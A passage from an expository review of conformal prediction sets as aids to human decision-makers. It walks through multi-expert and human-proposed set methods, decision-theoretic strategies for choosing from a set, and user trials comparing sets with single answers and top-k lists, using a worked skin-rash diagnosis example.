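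Learned deferral does worse with less data. Bary and colleagues estimate that on CIFAR-10H, learned deferral without a pretrained classifier needs at least 17,196 labels per expert to reliably beat their method, which they report uses up to 91.3% fewer labels. With a pretrained classifier, learned deferral needs at least 11,407, and their method uses 87% fewer.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) presents a method that chooses a group of experts for each case instead of a single expert. Every expert first gives an answer without seeing the prediction set. The method works out how strongly these answers support each label in the set, based on the experts' past mistakes, and takes the label with the most support as a provisional answer. It keeps the experts whose first answers support that label. Those experts then choose from the set,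 and the majority choice becomes the final answer.

In a simulation on CIFAR-10H with five experts, this method was right 98.1% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the network. One expert choosing from a set was right 96.6% to 97.7% of the time, and one expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. The method requires a table of each expert's past mistakes, which Paat and Shen estimated from 1,000 images. It also requires a first answer from all five experts on every case, so it doesn't save them any time. Bary and colleagues' method would be more useful to a hospital short of doctors.

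### Sets that start with the person

In all of these schemes, the model proposes the set. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) instead has the person propose a set first, and the model then removes or adds answers. The model uses two thresholds, typically a low one for keeping answers the person named and a higher one for adding answers the person left out.

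Suppose the doctor knows that the patient with the rash has started an antibiotic, and proposes eczema and drug rash. The model keeps any proposed diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.02 and adds any other diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. It therefore keeps eczema (0.46) and drug rash (0.03) and adds psoriasis (0.31). An ordinary set with a threshold of 0.20 would have left out drug rash.

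The designer sets one limit on how often the model may remove a true answer that the person had named, and another on how often it may fail to add a true answer that the person had missed. The method splits past cases by whether the person's set contained the true answer and computes a separate threshold for each group, so each limit has its own guarantee. The group where the person missed the true answer can be small if the person is usually right, so the designer may need many past cases to fill it.

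Noorani and colleagues tested the method on synthetic patient records with two OpenAI models. They used the top two diagnoses from a list that came with each record as the person's set, so no doctor took part.

| | Coverage | Average number of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Person's set | 87% | 1.95 |
| GPT-4o alone | 90% | 9.12 |
| Person's set revised by GPT-4o | 93% | 3.14 |
| GPT-5 alone | 93% | 1.95 |
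| Person's set revised by GPT-5 | 93% | 1.65 |

The person's proposal made the sets much shorter with the weaker model but only slightly shorter with GPT-5, a model from 2025. The proposal may help even less with stronger models, unless the person knows something that isn't in the record. The test measured only the sets, and a doctor would still have to choose a diagnosis from them.

People may change what they propose once they know how the model responds. A doctor who expects the model to fill gaps might name fewer diagnoses, and the old calibration cases would then no longer be representative. The same paper describes a version for this situation that adjusts a threshold after each case, once the true answer is known.

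Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend this to conversations in which the person and the model exchange messages and revise their sets several times. The designer decides what counts as an error. In the paper's experiments, the model did harm if it left out the true answer in any round where the person's latest set contained it, and it failed to help if both final sets lacked the true answer. The thresholds change only between conversations, and the system must learn the true answer after each one. With an adjustment step of 0.1, each error rate after 1,000 conversations is guaranteed to be no more than 1.1 percentage points above its limit, however people behave.

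They also tested the method on 50 online participants, who counted shapes in pictures they saw for one second. Each participant guessed a range of three numbers, saw a set from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked at the picture again for half a second and revised the guess. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the system with different limits.

In the version with strict limits on harm, participants whose range contained the true number abandoned it in 35.3% of trials when the model's set left it out, and in 5.1% when the set included it. The pictures may explain some of this difference, since those that mislead the model may also make people doubt themselves. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. Participants abandoned correct answers more often when the limit on harm was looser, and recovered from wrong ones more often when the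 model had to supply more of the missing answers. But each version had only about 17 participants, and because no group worked without the model, the study can't show whether the model improved their counting overall. When the model's set contained the true number and the participant's range did not, participants using one version adopted it in only 35.8% of trials.

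## Ways a person can choose from a set

When a prediction set contains more than one answer, Hullman and colleagues argue that there is no single best way for a person to choose between them. If a rational doctor has no information beyond what the model uses, calibrated probabilities are enough to work out the expected loss of each treatment and pick the lowest. A prediction set doesn't show which of its answers are more likely, so the doctor can't do that calculation without an extra assumption.

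The assumption can change the choice of treatment. Suppose the set for the rash photograph is eczema and psoriasis, with α = 0.1. Treatment A has a loss of 0 for eczema and 8 for psoriasis, while treatment B has a loss of 5 for either. The two treatments have equal losses for every other disease, so other diagnoses don't affect the choice. A is then better as long as psoriasis has less than 62.5% of the probability within the set. The model gave eczema 0.46 and psoriasis 0.31, which puts psoriasis at about 40%, so A is clearly better by the model's probabilities, but a doctor who sees only the two names can't know that.

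### What a set is worth

Hullman and colleagues measure the value of any signal, such as a probability or a set, by how much it could reduce expected loss. They imagine a perfectly rational person who knows how often each signal occurs with each true answer. Let R be the lowest expected loss this person can reach with the signal, and R₀ the lowest without it, when the person must treat every patient the same way. The value of the signal is R₀ − R. The researchers prefer expected loss to the share of correct answers because a sensible diagnosis can turn out wrong and some mistakes do more harm than others.

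In a hypothetical clinic, every patient has either eczema or psoriasis, and the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

| Share of patients | Probability of psoriasis | Prediction set | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | eczema | 0.8 | 5 |
| 25% | 0.25 | eczema, psoriasis | 2 | 5 |
| 25% | 0.75 | eczema, psoriasis | 6 | 5 |

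Without any signal, the best policy is to give everyone A, at an average loss of 2.40. A doctor who sees the probabilities gives B to the last group and reduces the average to 2.15, so the probabilities are worth 0.25. A doctor who sees only the sets can't tell the last two groups apart. Half of those patients have psoriasis, so the expected loss is 4 with A and 5 with B. The best policy is therefore still to give everyone A, and the sets are worth nothing. A doctor who gave B to everyone with a two-disease set would have an average loss of 2.90, which is worse than the 2.40 without sets.

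The result depends on the losses. If B had a loss of 3, the sets would be worth 0.50 and the probabilities 0.75. These sets can never be worth more than the probabilities, because they contain only part of the information in the probabilities.

This measure gives an upper limit on the benefit, which real doctors will not reach. It also assumes the doctor knows how sets relate to diagnoses but learns nothing from the photograph. A doctor who knew exactly how photographs relate to diagnoses would gain nothing from the sets. Hullman and colleagues point out that sets make sense as an aid only for people whose knowledge lies between these two extremes.

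The comparison also favours probabilities by assuming that they are calibrated. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of labels, and that even when probabilities are perfect, people may not use them as the theory prescribes. The researchers therefore don't conclude that designers should avoid sets.

### Strategies for using a set

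Hullman and colleagues write down several strategies that people might plausibly follow.

The simplest way is to treat every diagnosis in the set as equally likely. The doctor gives eczema and psoriasis a probability of 0.5 each and ignores the possibility that the set may have missed the true diagnosis. The expected loss of A is then 4, so the doctor chooses A.

Another strategy is to check an existing opinion against the set, which some participants in an image-labelling experiment said they did. Suppose the doctor's initial probabilities are 0.6 for psoriasis, 0.2 for eczema and 0.2 for everything else. The set's target coverage is 90%, so the doctor now gives it a total probability of 0.9 and everything outside it 0.1, keeping the old proportions within each part. Psoriasis gets 0.9 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.675 and eczema gets 0.225. Psoriasis has 75% of the probability within the set, so the doctor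 chooses B.

This strategy treats an average over many patients as the probability for one set, which can give odd results. A doctor who was already 95% sure that the patient had one of these two diseases would become only 90% sure after seeing a set with exactly those two.

A cautious doctor might instead compare the worst loss under each treatment, assuming the set contains the patient's disease. The worst loss is 8 for A and 5 for B, so this doctor also chooses B. The table leaves out losses from diseases outside the set, which are the same for both treatments.

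| Strategy | Loss of A | Loss of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, rescaled within the set | 3.2 | 5.0 | A |
| Equal belief in each member | 4.0 | 5.0 | A |
| Prior opinion checked against the set | 5.4 | 4.5 | B |
| Worst case within the set | 8.0 | 5.0 | B |

Doctors who see the same set and agree about the losses can therefore choose different treatments. To predict the effect of sets, a designer needs to know which strategy people will use or have a statistical model of their choices.

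A set can also save effort. A doctor with five minutes can't check for every skin disease, but if the set contains only eczema and psoriasis, the doctor can ask for a photograph of the patient's elbows to help tell them apart. Hullman and colleagues describe this with a model from economics in which gathering information takes effort, and people stop when learning more is no longer worth it. The set narrows the possibilities without effort from the doctor, leaving more time to distinguish between the remaining ones.

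### Guarding against the worst case

A cautious doctor has a stronger reason to use sets. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who chooses an action and promises a maximum loss, which the actual loss may exceed in no more than a share α of cases. The person wants the promised maximum to be as low as possible on average. If the set contains eczema and psoriasis, the doctor can promise a loss of at most 8 with A or 5 with B, so B is the right choice.

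Kiyani and colleagues proved that if the person knows only the sets and their coverage, the worst-case rule gives the best protection against the least favourable population that fits that coverage. The proof requires α to be below 0.5. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) also points out that this rule gives the lowest upper limit on the loss of all the ways to act on a set.

They also proved that this person loses nothing by using well-designed sets instead of the full probabilities. For each patient, the best possible treatment and promise determine a set containing every diagnosis for which that treatment would keep the promise. This set misses the true diagnosis only when the promise fails, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. Applying the worst-case rule to it gives a promise at least as good as the original.

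Sets designed this way depend on the losses of the available treatments, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary conformal sets, which are built without using those losses. If the clinic added a new treatment, it might need different sets.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, with four possible actions. No doctors took part. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility, according to a calibrated model, gave the best average utility but led to no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, their method reduced that share to under 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%.

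A defender of expected utility could reply that the utilities were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 10, a missed COVID-19 case had a utility of 0 and unnecessary tests on a healthy patient had 4. If missing the disease is much worse than this 4-point difference implies, the utilities should reflect that, and the calibrated model would then recommend more tests too.

The worst-case rule also ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show that this is a mistake for someone who wants a low expected loss. If an action's worst loss is L inside the set and M outside it, its highest possible expected loss is

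L + α × max(0, M − L).

Suppose B would be dangerous for a patient with drug rash, with a loss of 100, and A's loss is never more than 8. With α = 0.1, B's figure is 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14.5 and A's is 8, so the doctor should choose A. The derivation assumes 90% coverage for every kind of patient, which ordinary conformal sets don't guarantee.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten. The average loss of Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply at larger values of α. Wang and Dobriban's method stayed stable and did nearly as well as acting on calibrated probabilities, which supports the reply about utilities.

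Another weakness is that the promise holds only on average over all actions. Suppose that 900 patients get a cream and 100 get surgery, and the promise fails for 54 of the cream patients and 46 of the surgery patients. The overall failure rate is 10%, as intended, but the rate for surgery is 46%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each action so that the promise holds for each one. A drawback is that there may be a better policy that sets of this kind can't produce.

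On the same X-ray task with α = 0.05, only their method met the target for every action. But its sets contained 3.37 of the four labels on average, compared with 3.25 for the earlier method. A doctor would learn very little from sets that large. The sets are useful mainly for calculating a recommended action, so these results provide little evidence about whether a person should see them.

### When the action changes the outcome

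So far, the unknown has been the patient's disease, which is the same whichever treatment the doctor chooses. The unknown could instead be whether the rash will clear within a month, which may depend on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the worst-case results to such decisions by giving each treatment its own set of possible outcomes.

Even if each treatment's sets have 90% coverage, the sets chosen by the worst-case rule can have less. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, A's set wrongly leaves out a bad outcome for 100, and B's set does so for a different 100. Leaving out a bad outcome makes a treatment look safer, so the rule could choose the treatment with the faulty set for all 200 patients. The chosen sets would then miss the actual outcome for 20% of patients.

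Zheng and Jin instead require 90% coverage for the set of whichever treatment the rule chooses. They proved that the worst-case rule still gives the best protection when only the sets and their coverage are known, and that well-designed sets still do as well as choosing treatments and promises directly.

To build the sets, the method first uses part of the data to determine which treatment each kind of patient would get. It then calibrates on past patients who received that treatment, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. The clinic therefore needs records in which similar patients received different treatments, and a good estimate of how likely each treatment was.

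They tested the method on records of 64,000 customers whom a retailer had randomly assigned to receive a marketing email or not. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. At every error level tested, they could promise a higher minimum utility on average than with Kiyani and colleagues' method, which used one set for both actions, and coverage stayed close to the target. The comparison did not measure the utility the retailer would actually have gained.

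### When the expert knows more than the model

Even calibrated probabilities can mislead a doctor who has information that the model lacks, such as the patient's recent antibiotic. Suppose that 90% of patients with drug rash have recently taken an antibiotic, compared with 5% of patients with each of the other conditions, whatever their photographs look like. The model's probability of 0.03 for drug rash should then rise to

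(0.03 × 0.90) / (0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 0.36.

Drug rash is now the likeliest diagnosis, ahead of eczema at 0.30.

With a plain set, the doctor can't make this correction. The set shows only that drug rash had a probability below 0.20. Taking the antibiotic into account would raise a probability of 0.19 to 0.81, but a probability of 0.001 to only about 0.02. The strategies above don't solve the problem. Dividing belief evenly gives drug rash a probability of zero, checking a prior opinion limits it to 0.1, and the worst-case rule leaves it out. With the method of Noorani and colleagues, drug rash can stay in the set if the doctor names it first, but the doctor still doesn't learn how likely it is.

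Hullman and colleagues say that the ideal aid would combine the doctor's forecast with the model's. Its probabilities would be calibrated even within groups of cases that received the same forecasts from the doctor and the model. For example, if the doctor puts the chance of drug rash at 50%, the model at 3% and the combined system at 36%, about 36% of such patients should have it. Building such a system requires many past cases with the doctor's own forecast on record.

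A less demanding approach is to make the model's confidence fit the expert's. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) studies predictions with two possible outcomes. Its alignment condition is, roughly, that an outcome must not become less likely when both the person and the model become more confident in it. A rational person can then make the best decisions by trusting the model more as its confidence rises. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that perfect alignment of this kind makes it easier to learn the best way to combine the two confidences.

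## Trials of sets against no help, one answer and fixed-length lists

People who use the same set differently can reach different decisions, so experiments are needed to find out whether sets help. The trials in this section tested lenient use, in which people could also answer from outside the set. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not trained professionals, and they labelled photographs, texts or voice recordings.

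### A small comparison with one answer

Babbar and colleagues showed 30 people the same 18 photographs from CIFAR-100. Half saw the model's top answer beside each photograph, and the other half saw a RAPS set with a 90% coverage target. Both groups labelled 76% of the photographs correctly, but the group with sets found the model more useful (6.9 out of 10, against 5.4) and trusted it more (8.0 against 5.9).

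With only 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of several points. Still, the sets did not produce more correct answers even though the choice of photographs favoured them. The researchers picked six of the 18 photographs because the model's top answer was wrong and the set contained the right one. That share of errors was realistic, since the model was wrong on about 35% of CIFAR-100 photographs. But sets with 90% coverage would normally miss the right label for about 10 of every 35 errors, and in the study they missed none.

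In a second study, with 60 people, Babbar and colleagues compared ordinary sets with their scheme, which defers some cases before building the sets. Participants were right 76% of the time with the scheme and 67% with ordinary sets. The researchers had again picked the photographs to show the scheme's strengths. For 12 of the 15 photographs, both sets contained the right label and the scheme's set was shorter. Participants were right on these 88% of the time with the scheme and 81% with ordinary sets, a difference that could be due to chance. For the other three, the scheme deferred and the ordinary set lacked the right label. Participants with ordinary sets chose a wrong label from the set 93% of the time on these three.

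According to the paper's abstract, sets improve performance over a single answer, but accuracy was equal in the only direct comparison. Later papers repeat versions of the claim. For example, Noorani and colleagues cite the work as evidence that sets can make people more accurate.

### Sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a much larger trial with 450 people. They randomly assigned 50 people to each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help: none, a list of the model's top three answers, or a RAPS set. To make the comparison fair, they measured how often the top-3 list contained the right answer on calibration cases, then built sets with the same target coverage. The table shows how the models and displays performed on the test cases.

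| Task | Possible labels | Model's top answer right | Top-3 list contains right answer | Set contains right answer | Average set length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The photographs showed everyday objects from awkward angles, and participants saw each one for 0.22 seconds. In the third task, they had to say whether a highlighted name belonged to, for example, an athlete, a company or a river. Everyone practised on 20 cases, then answered 50 more, or 100 in the photograph task. The screen listed all the possible labels. For the groups with help, it also showed the probability that the list or set contained the right answer. It didn't show scores for individual labels or which label the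 model ranked highest. Participants saw the right answer after each response and earned more for being accurate.

The table below compares accuracy between the groups. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect on accuracy. The effect size, d, is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy between participants.

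| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| List better than no help | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
| Set better than no help | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p = 0.000000005, d = 1.0 | p = 0.00000003, d = 1.0 |
| Set better than list | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 |

People did better with sets than with lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists. The effect sizes imply that people without help were right about half the time, so sets improved accuracy by roughly ten points, and lists of three answers provided most of that gain.

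The p-values come from one-sided tests, which assume in advance which display will do better. Doubling them for a two-sided test would still leave every comparison between sets and lists below the usual threshold of 0.05. Cresswell and colleagues registered their plan before the trial but later changed the statistical test. They also replaced a collection of tweets with the Wikipedia sentences, because many of the tweets weren't in English.

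Sets did not consistently save time. People with sets were the fastest group in two tasks, but people without help were fastest at judging emotions. The only clear differences were in the name task, where people with sets were faster than both other groups (d = 0.9 in each comparison).

### The role of singletons

Cresswell and colleagues also grouped the test cases by the length of their conformal sets and compared the three groups of participants on the same cases. Sets helped most when they contained a single label. People without help also did worse on cases with longer sets, so cases that were difficult for the model tended to be difficult for people too.

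Two follow-up runs with 150 new participants suggest that showing people fewer singletons lowers their accuracy. In the emotion task, the researchers used a less well-tuned version of RAPS, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and participants' accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. Participants did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but they saw fewer singletons. The fall is small enough to be due to chance, and these runs were not part of the registered plan.

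The other run repeated the photograph task with a weaker model, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the stronger model. People with sets did much better with the stronger model, while people with top-3 lists improved less. A stronger model produces more sets with only one answer, but a top-3 list always has three.

People might have done as well without sets if they had seen the model's top answer and its score, but no group in the trial saw that display. A set with one answer reveals the model's top answer and shows that the model is confident in it. The top-3 list revealed neither, because it had no scores and did not show the model's ranking.

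Participants were free to ignore the sets but rarely did. In the emotion task, the screen said that the set had a 92% chance of containing the right answer, and participants chose from it 92% of the time. In the other tasks, the two rates were within about a point of each other. With top-3 lists, people chose from the list at a rate slightly above its stated coverage. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may better show people when to trust them. But matching rates don't show that people left the set in the right cases, because someone could reject 8% of the sets and still reject ones that contained the right answer.

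Choosing within the set was the harder problem. In the emotion task, sets contained the right answer for 91.8% of comments, but participants gave the right answer for only 59.1%. So for at least about a third of comments, the right answer was in the set and the participant chose something else.

### A thousand labels, with clear and corrupted photographs

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) included the single-answer condition that Cresswell and colleagues had left out. They recruited 600 people in the United States, 150 for each of four conditions, and used the answers of 599. One group had no help, another saw the model's top answer with its score, and a third saw the top ten answers with their scores. The fourth group saw a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target, with labels listed in order of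 confidence but without scores.

Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, choosing among 1,000 labels. They could type a word or search a tree of categories that included sample pictures. Four photographs were normal, and the researchers had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur or artificial snow or frost to imitate distribution shift. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct label on top of a fixed payment.

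People without help were right 41% of the time. Accuracy rose to 63% with one answer, 64% with a list of ten and 66% with prediction sets, so the kind of help mattered much less than having some. The table shows the results for normal and corrupted photographs separately and adds the accuracy of the model's top answer.

| Photographs | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
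| Normal | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

The results behind these averages differed greatly between kinds of photograph. Zhang and colleagues used 80 photographs in eight equal groups, one for each combination of normal or corrupted, easy or hard, and shorter or longer set. They called a photograph hard if the model gave the right label a probability below about 0.49.

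Sets did worst on easy photographs. The model's top answer was right for every easy photograph in the trial, so the other labels could only distract people. On easy corrupted photographs, people were right 89.6% of the time with one answer, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with sets. For half of these photographs, the sets averaged only 5 labels, and people did about as well with those as with sets averaging 28, so length alone can't explain why people did better with the list of ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores helped people find the right label in the list.

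On hard normal photographs, the result depended on set length. When sets averaged 8 labels, people using them were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for those given a list of ten answers and 55.6% for those given one answer. The plausible ranges for sets and ten answers overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance. When sets averaged about 52 labels, people using them were right only 52.8% of the time.

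Prediction sets had their clearest advantage on hard corrupted photographs. The table shows how often people were right and how often the display contained the right label.

| Hard corrupted photographs | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels: people right | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Same photographs: right label shown | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
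| Sets averaging 91 labels: people right | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |
| Same photographs: right label shown | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |

People were nearly twice as accurate with prediction sets as without help when the sets averaged 30 labels, but no more accurate when they averaged 91. On the photographs with the larger sets, people still did better with sets than with one answer or ten, but only because those two displays made them less accurate than no help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing no predictions may be better in such cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) develops a method for learning when to disclose information and tests it on recorded answers from two earlier studies, one without help and one with prediction sets.

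Oddly, people without help did twice as well on the photographs with the longest sets as on those with shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues don't have a firm explanation. Each group contained only ten photographs, so a few unusual ones could be responsible. Their analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between individual photographs, so the results could vary more with new photographs than the published ranges show.

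The choice of photographs also raised the sets' coverage. The sets contained the right label for 95% of the corrupted photographs in the trial, although the coverage guarantee does not extend to corrupted photographs. They contained it for only about 80% of all the photographs to which the researchers applied the same five corruptions. The top-10 list contained the right label about 70% of the time in both groups. In an ordinary sample, the sets would still have had better coverage than the list, but by about 10 points instead of 25.

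Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, wrote in *conformal prediction and people* (2024) that the results are most informative when designers expect prediction sets to hold up better than other displays under unexpected changes, but she doubted that designers would usually know this in advance.

Participants did not value the sets more than the other displays. When asked what they would pay to use the same display in another round, they offered an average of $1.70 for one answer, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for sets. The displays had raised earnings by 86 to 98 cents compared with no help, and sets had raised them the most. These figures and the trust ratings in Babbar and colleagues' study suggest that people's opinions of a display are a poor guide to how much it helps them.

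### Why the results differ

Cresswell and colleagues found that sets beat lists in every task, while Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference on normal photographs. One reason is that Cresswell and colleagues' top-3 lists had neither scores nor a ranking, so only the sets indicated how confident the model was. Zhang and colleagues conveyed the model's confidence in another way, by giving scores with both the single answer and the list of ten. The evidence therefore supports telling people how confident the model is, but it doesn't show that a set is the best way to do it, and neither trial tested sets with scores.

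The sets also differed greatly in length. Cresswell and colleagues' sets averaged about two labels out of a possible 10 or 20. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 possible labels, and the average set length in their eight groups of photographs ranged from 2.6 to 91. A participant could compare two emotions quickly, but reading dozens of object names takes effort and gives more opportunities to pick a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who answered wrongly had often passed over the right label in the set.

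Those sets were long partly because the researchers wanted to compare shorter and longer sets. In their full collection of normal photographs, about 56% of the sets had at most one label, so an ordinary sample would have given people more of the singletons that helped most in the other trial. But a singleton is only the model's top answer without its score, so more singletons would probably bring the results for sets closer to those for the single-answer display without putting them far ahead.

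The large number of labels also explains why every display helped so much in Zhang and colleagues' trial. Someone who recognised a dog still had to find the right breed among the 1,000 labels, and even a wrong suggestion could lead them to the right part of the tree. Cresswell and colleagues' participants could see every possible label, so a suggestion saved them less searching.

Only Cresswell and colleagues matched the coverage of the sets and lists. In the other trial, the sets contained the right label far more often than the list of ten did on hard corrupted photographs. This may have helped people do better with the sets, and a much longer fixed list might have produced some of the same benefit. A trial that matched coverage and showed scores with both sets and lists could separate the effect of varying length from the effects of coverage and scores.

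### Later evidence

Another team led by Cresswell ran a second trial with free choice of answer, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 600 new participants for three new tasks. Participants identified occupations from photographs shown for one second, identified occupations from short biographies, or judged the emotion in voice recordings. The trial compared no help with three kinds of variable-length set, all with a 90% coverage target, but had no single-answer or fixed-length display.

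The researchers reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a right answer with and without sets. If a person is right 60% of the time without help, the odds are 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.4 raises them to 2.1 to 1, which means being right about 68% of the time. The table gives the range across groups of people in the photographs, texts or recordings. (The gains differed between these groups, which was the main subject of the study.)

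| Task | Ordinary conformal sets | Sets without a conformal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations in photographs | 1.06–1.34 | 1.07–1.19 |
| Occupations in biographies | 1.46–1.63 | 1.42–1.91 |
| Emotions in voices | 1.34–1.36 | 1.30–1.32 |

The trial supports the earlier finding that people do better with sets than with no help, although the gains were small and mostly uncertain for photographs. The sets in the right-hand column included every label above a probability threshold, which the researchers adjusted until coverage on held-out cases was close to 90%. Participants did about as well with these as with conformal sets, which shows that the conformal guarantee was not what made the sets useful. A guarantee can still matter to a designer who has to promise a certain coverage, but the person making the decision benefits from which labels are in the set and how many there are.

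*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites three papers from 2023 and 2024 as empirical evidence that sets are useful to human decision makers. Two are the larger 2024 trials, but the third, by Straitouri and colleagues on improving expert predictions, used simulated experts. The 2026 paper also notes a continuing gap between progress in conformal methods and their practical impact. Hullman and colleagues likewise call the value of sets for human decisions "elusive".

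### Against the model alone

In two of the three tasks in Cresswell and colleagues' first trial, people given prediction sets did worse than the model would have done alone. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, while the model was right 67.2% of the time. The model was also more accurate at classifying names, where its top answer was right 91.1% of the time. If accuracy were the only concern, it would have been best in both tasks to use the model's answer without asking anyone.

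In the photograph task, by contrast, people were more accurate than the model even without help, and sets improved their accuracy further, so this was a case of complementarity. The model's accuracy varied more across kinds of object than people's did. For some objects, such as backpacks and candles, people with sets did better than either people or the model alone.

Differences in training may help explain these results. The models for emotions and names were trained on other examples from the same collections, and so had learned how the original annotators used each label. Participants had only a short introduction and 20 practice cases. The photograph model lacked this advantage because the researchers did not train it on that collection. The model's lead in the emotion task may come partly from having learned the annotators' habits, rather than from a better understanding of emotion.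 But a model trained on an organisation's own past cases would have the same advantage.

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with sets matched the model on normal photographs and beat it by 11 points on corrupted ones. The tie on normal photographs probably overstates how well people did compared with the model, because the researchers included many hard photographs, on which the model was often wrong. It was right 73% of the time in the trial, compared with 82.5% in the full collection. On easy photographs, the model was always right in the trial and people with help were not, so it would probably have done better than them in a more typical sample. People's lead on corrupted photographs is better evidence of complementarity, because the model did better on those in the trial (52%) than on such photographs in general (about 43%).

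Models have improved greatly since these trials, which used models such as CLIP, an image model from 2021, and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The follow-up run with a weaker photograph model suggests that people given sets do better when the model is better. But a better model is harder for people to outperform, and its sets may add nothing to its top answer. Once that answer alone meets the target coverage, no set needs a second label, and people can improve on the model only by rejecting its answer when it is wrong. A designer could raise the target to get longer sets for the hardest cases, but those cases would be rare, and people would still have to choose the right label.

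Participants in these trials judged the same photographs, texts and recordings as the model, and in one task they saw each photograph for only a fraction of a second. The trials therefore did not test people who know things the model doesn't, and the results are a poor guide to what a doctor with a patient's full history could do with a prediction set. They are more relevant to routine labelling, where the person and the model have the same information and a current model may not need the person's help.

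People can sometimes improve results even when the model is better at the task than they are. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about controlling wildfires. The AI was far better at the game than people playing without help. Players who had to choose from actions narrowed down by a system based on the AI did about 30% better than unaided players and over 2% better than the AI alone.

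## Fitting the sets to the expert and requiring a choice from them

The wildfire players had to choose from the AI's list, whereas participants in the earlier trials could ignore the sets. The researchers in those trials also fixed the target coverage without considering how good the participants were. Coverage matters more when experts must choose from the set, because they are certain to be wrong whenever it lacks the true answer. One group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany has done most of the research on fitting sets to the expert.

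### The cost of a shorter set

A shorter set is easier to choose from, but it misses the true answer more often. Suppose a doctor who chooses among all five diagnoses is right for 60% of patients, whatever their disease. The doctor mistakes eczema for psoriasis 20% of the time, and psoriasis for eczema equally often. If the doctor must choose between these two and still favors the right one by three to one, they are right 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the time when the pair contains the true diagnosis, and always wrong when it doesn't. The pair raises the doctor's accuracy above 60% only if it contains the true diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

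For the rash photograph, the model gives the pair a total probability of 0.77. If that is accurate, the doctor would be right 0.77 × 0.75 = 58% of the time, slightly less often than without a set. The table adds the other diagnoses one at a time. It assumes that 90% of the doctor's unaided answers would fall within the top three diagnoses when those include the true one, and 95% within the top four.

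| Diagnoses in the set | Coverage | Doctor right when the set contains the true diagnosis | Doctor right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 46% | 100% | 46% |
| Eczema, psoriasis | 77% | 75% | 58% |
| Also ringworm | 92% | 67% | 61% |
| Also lichen planus | 97% | 63% | 61% |
| All five | 100% | 60% | 60% |

In this example, a set helps only if its coverage is higher than the share of the doctor's own answers that would fall inside it anyway. A doctor who seldom considers implausible diagnoses gains little from a system that removes them.

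*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extreme kinds of chooser. One always recognises the true answer if the set contains it, so their accuracy equals the coverage, and leaving any answer out of the set can only lower it. The other picks from the set at random. For the rash photograph, this chooser would be right 46% of the time with eczema alone but 38.5% of the time with the pair. Most experts are in between, and better ones need longer sets.

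### Predicting choices from past mistakes

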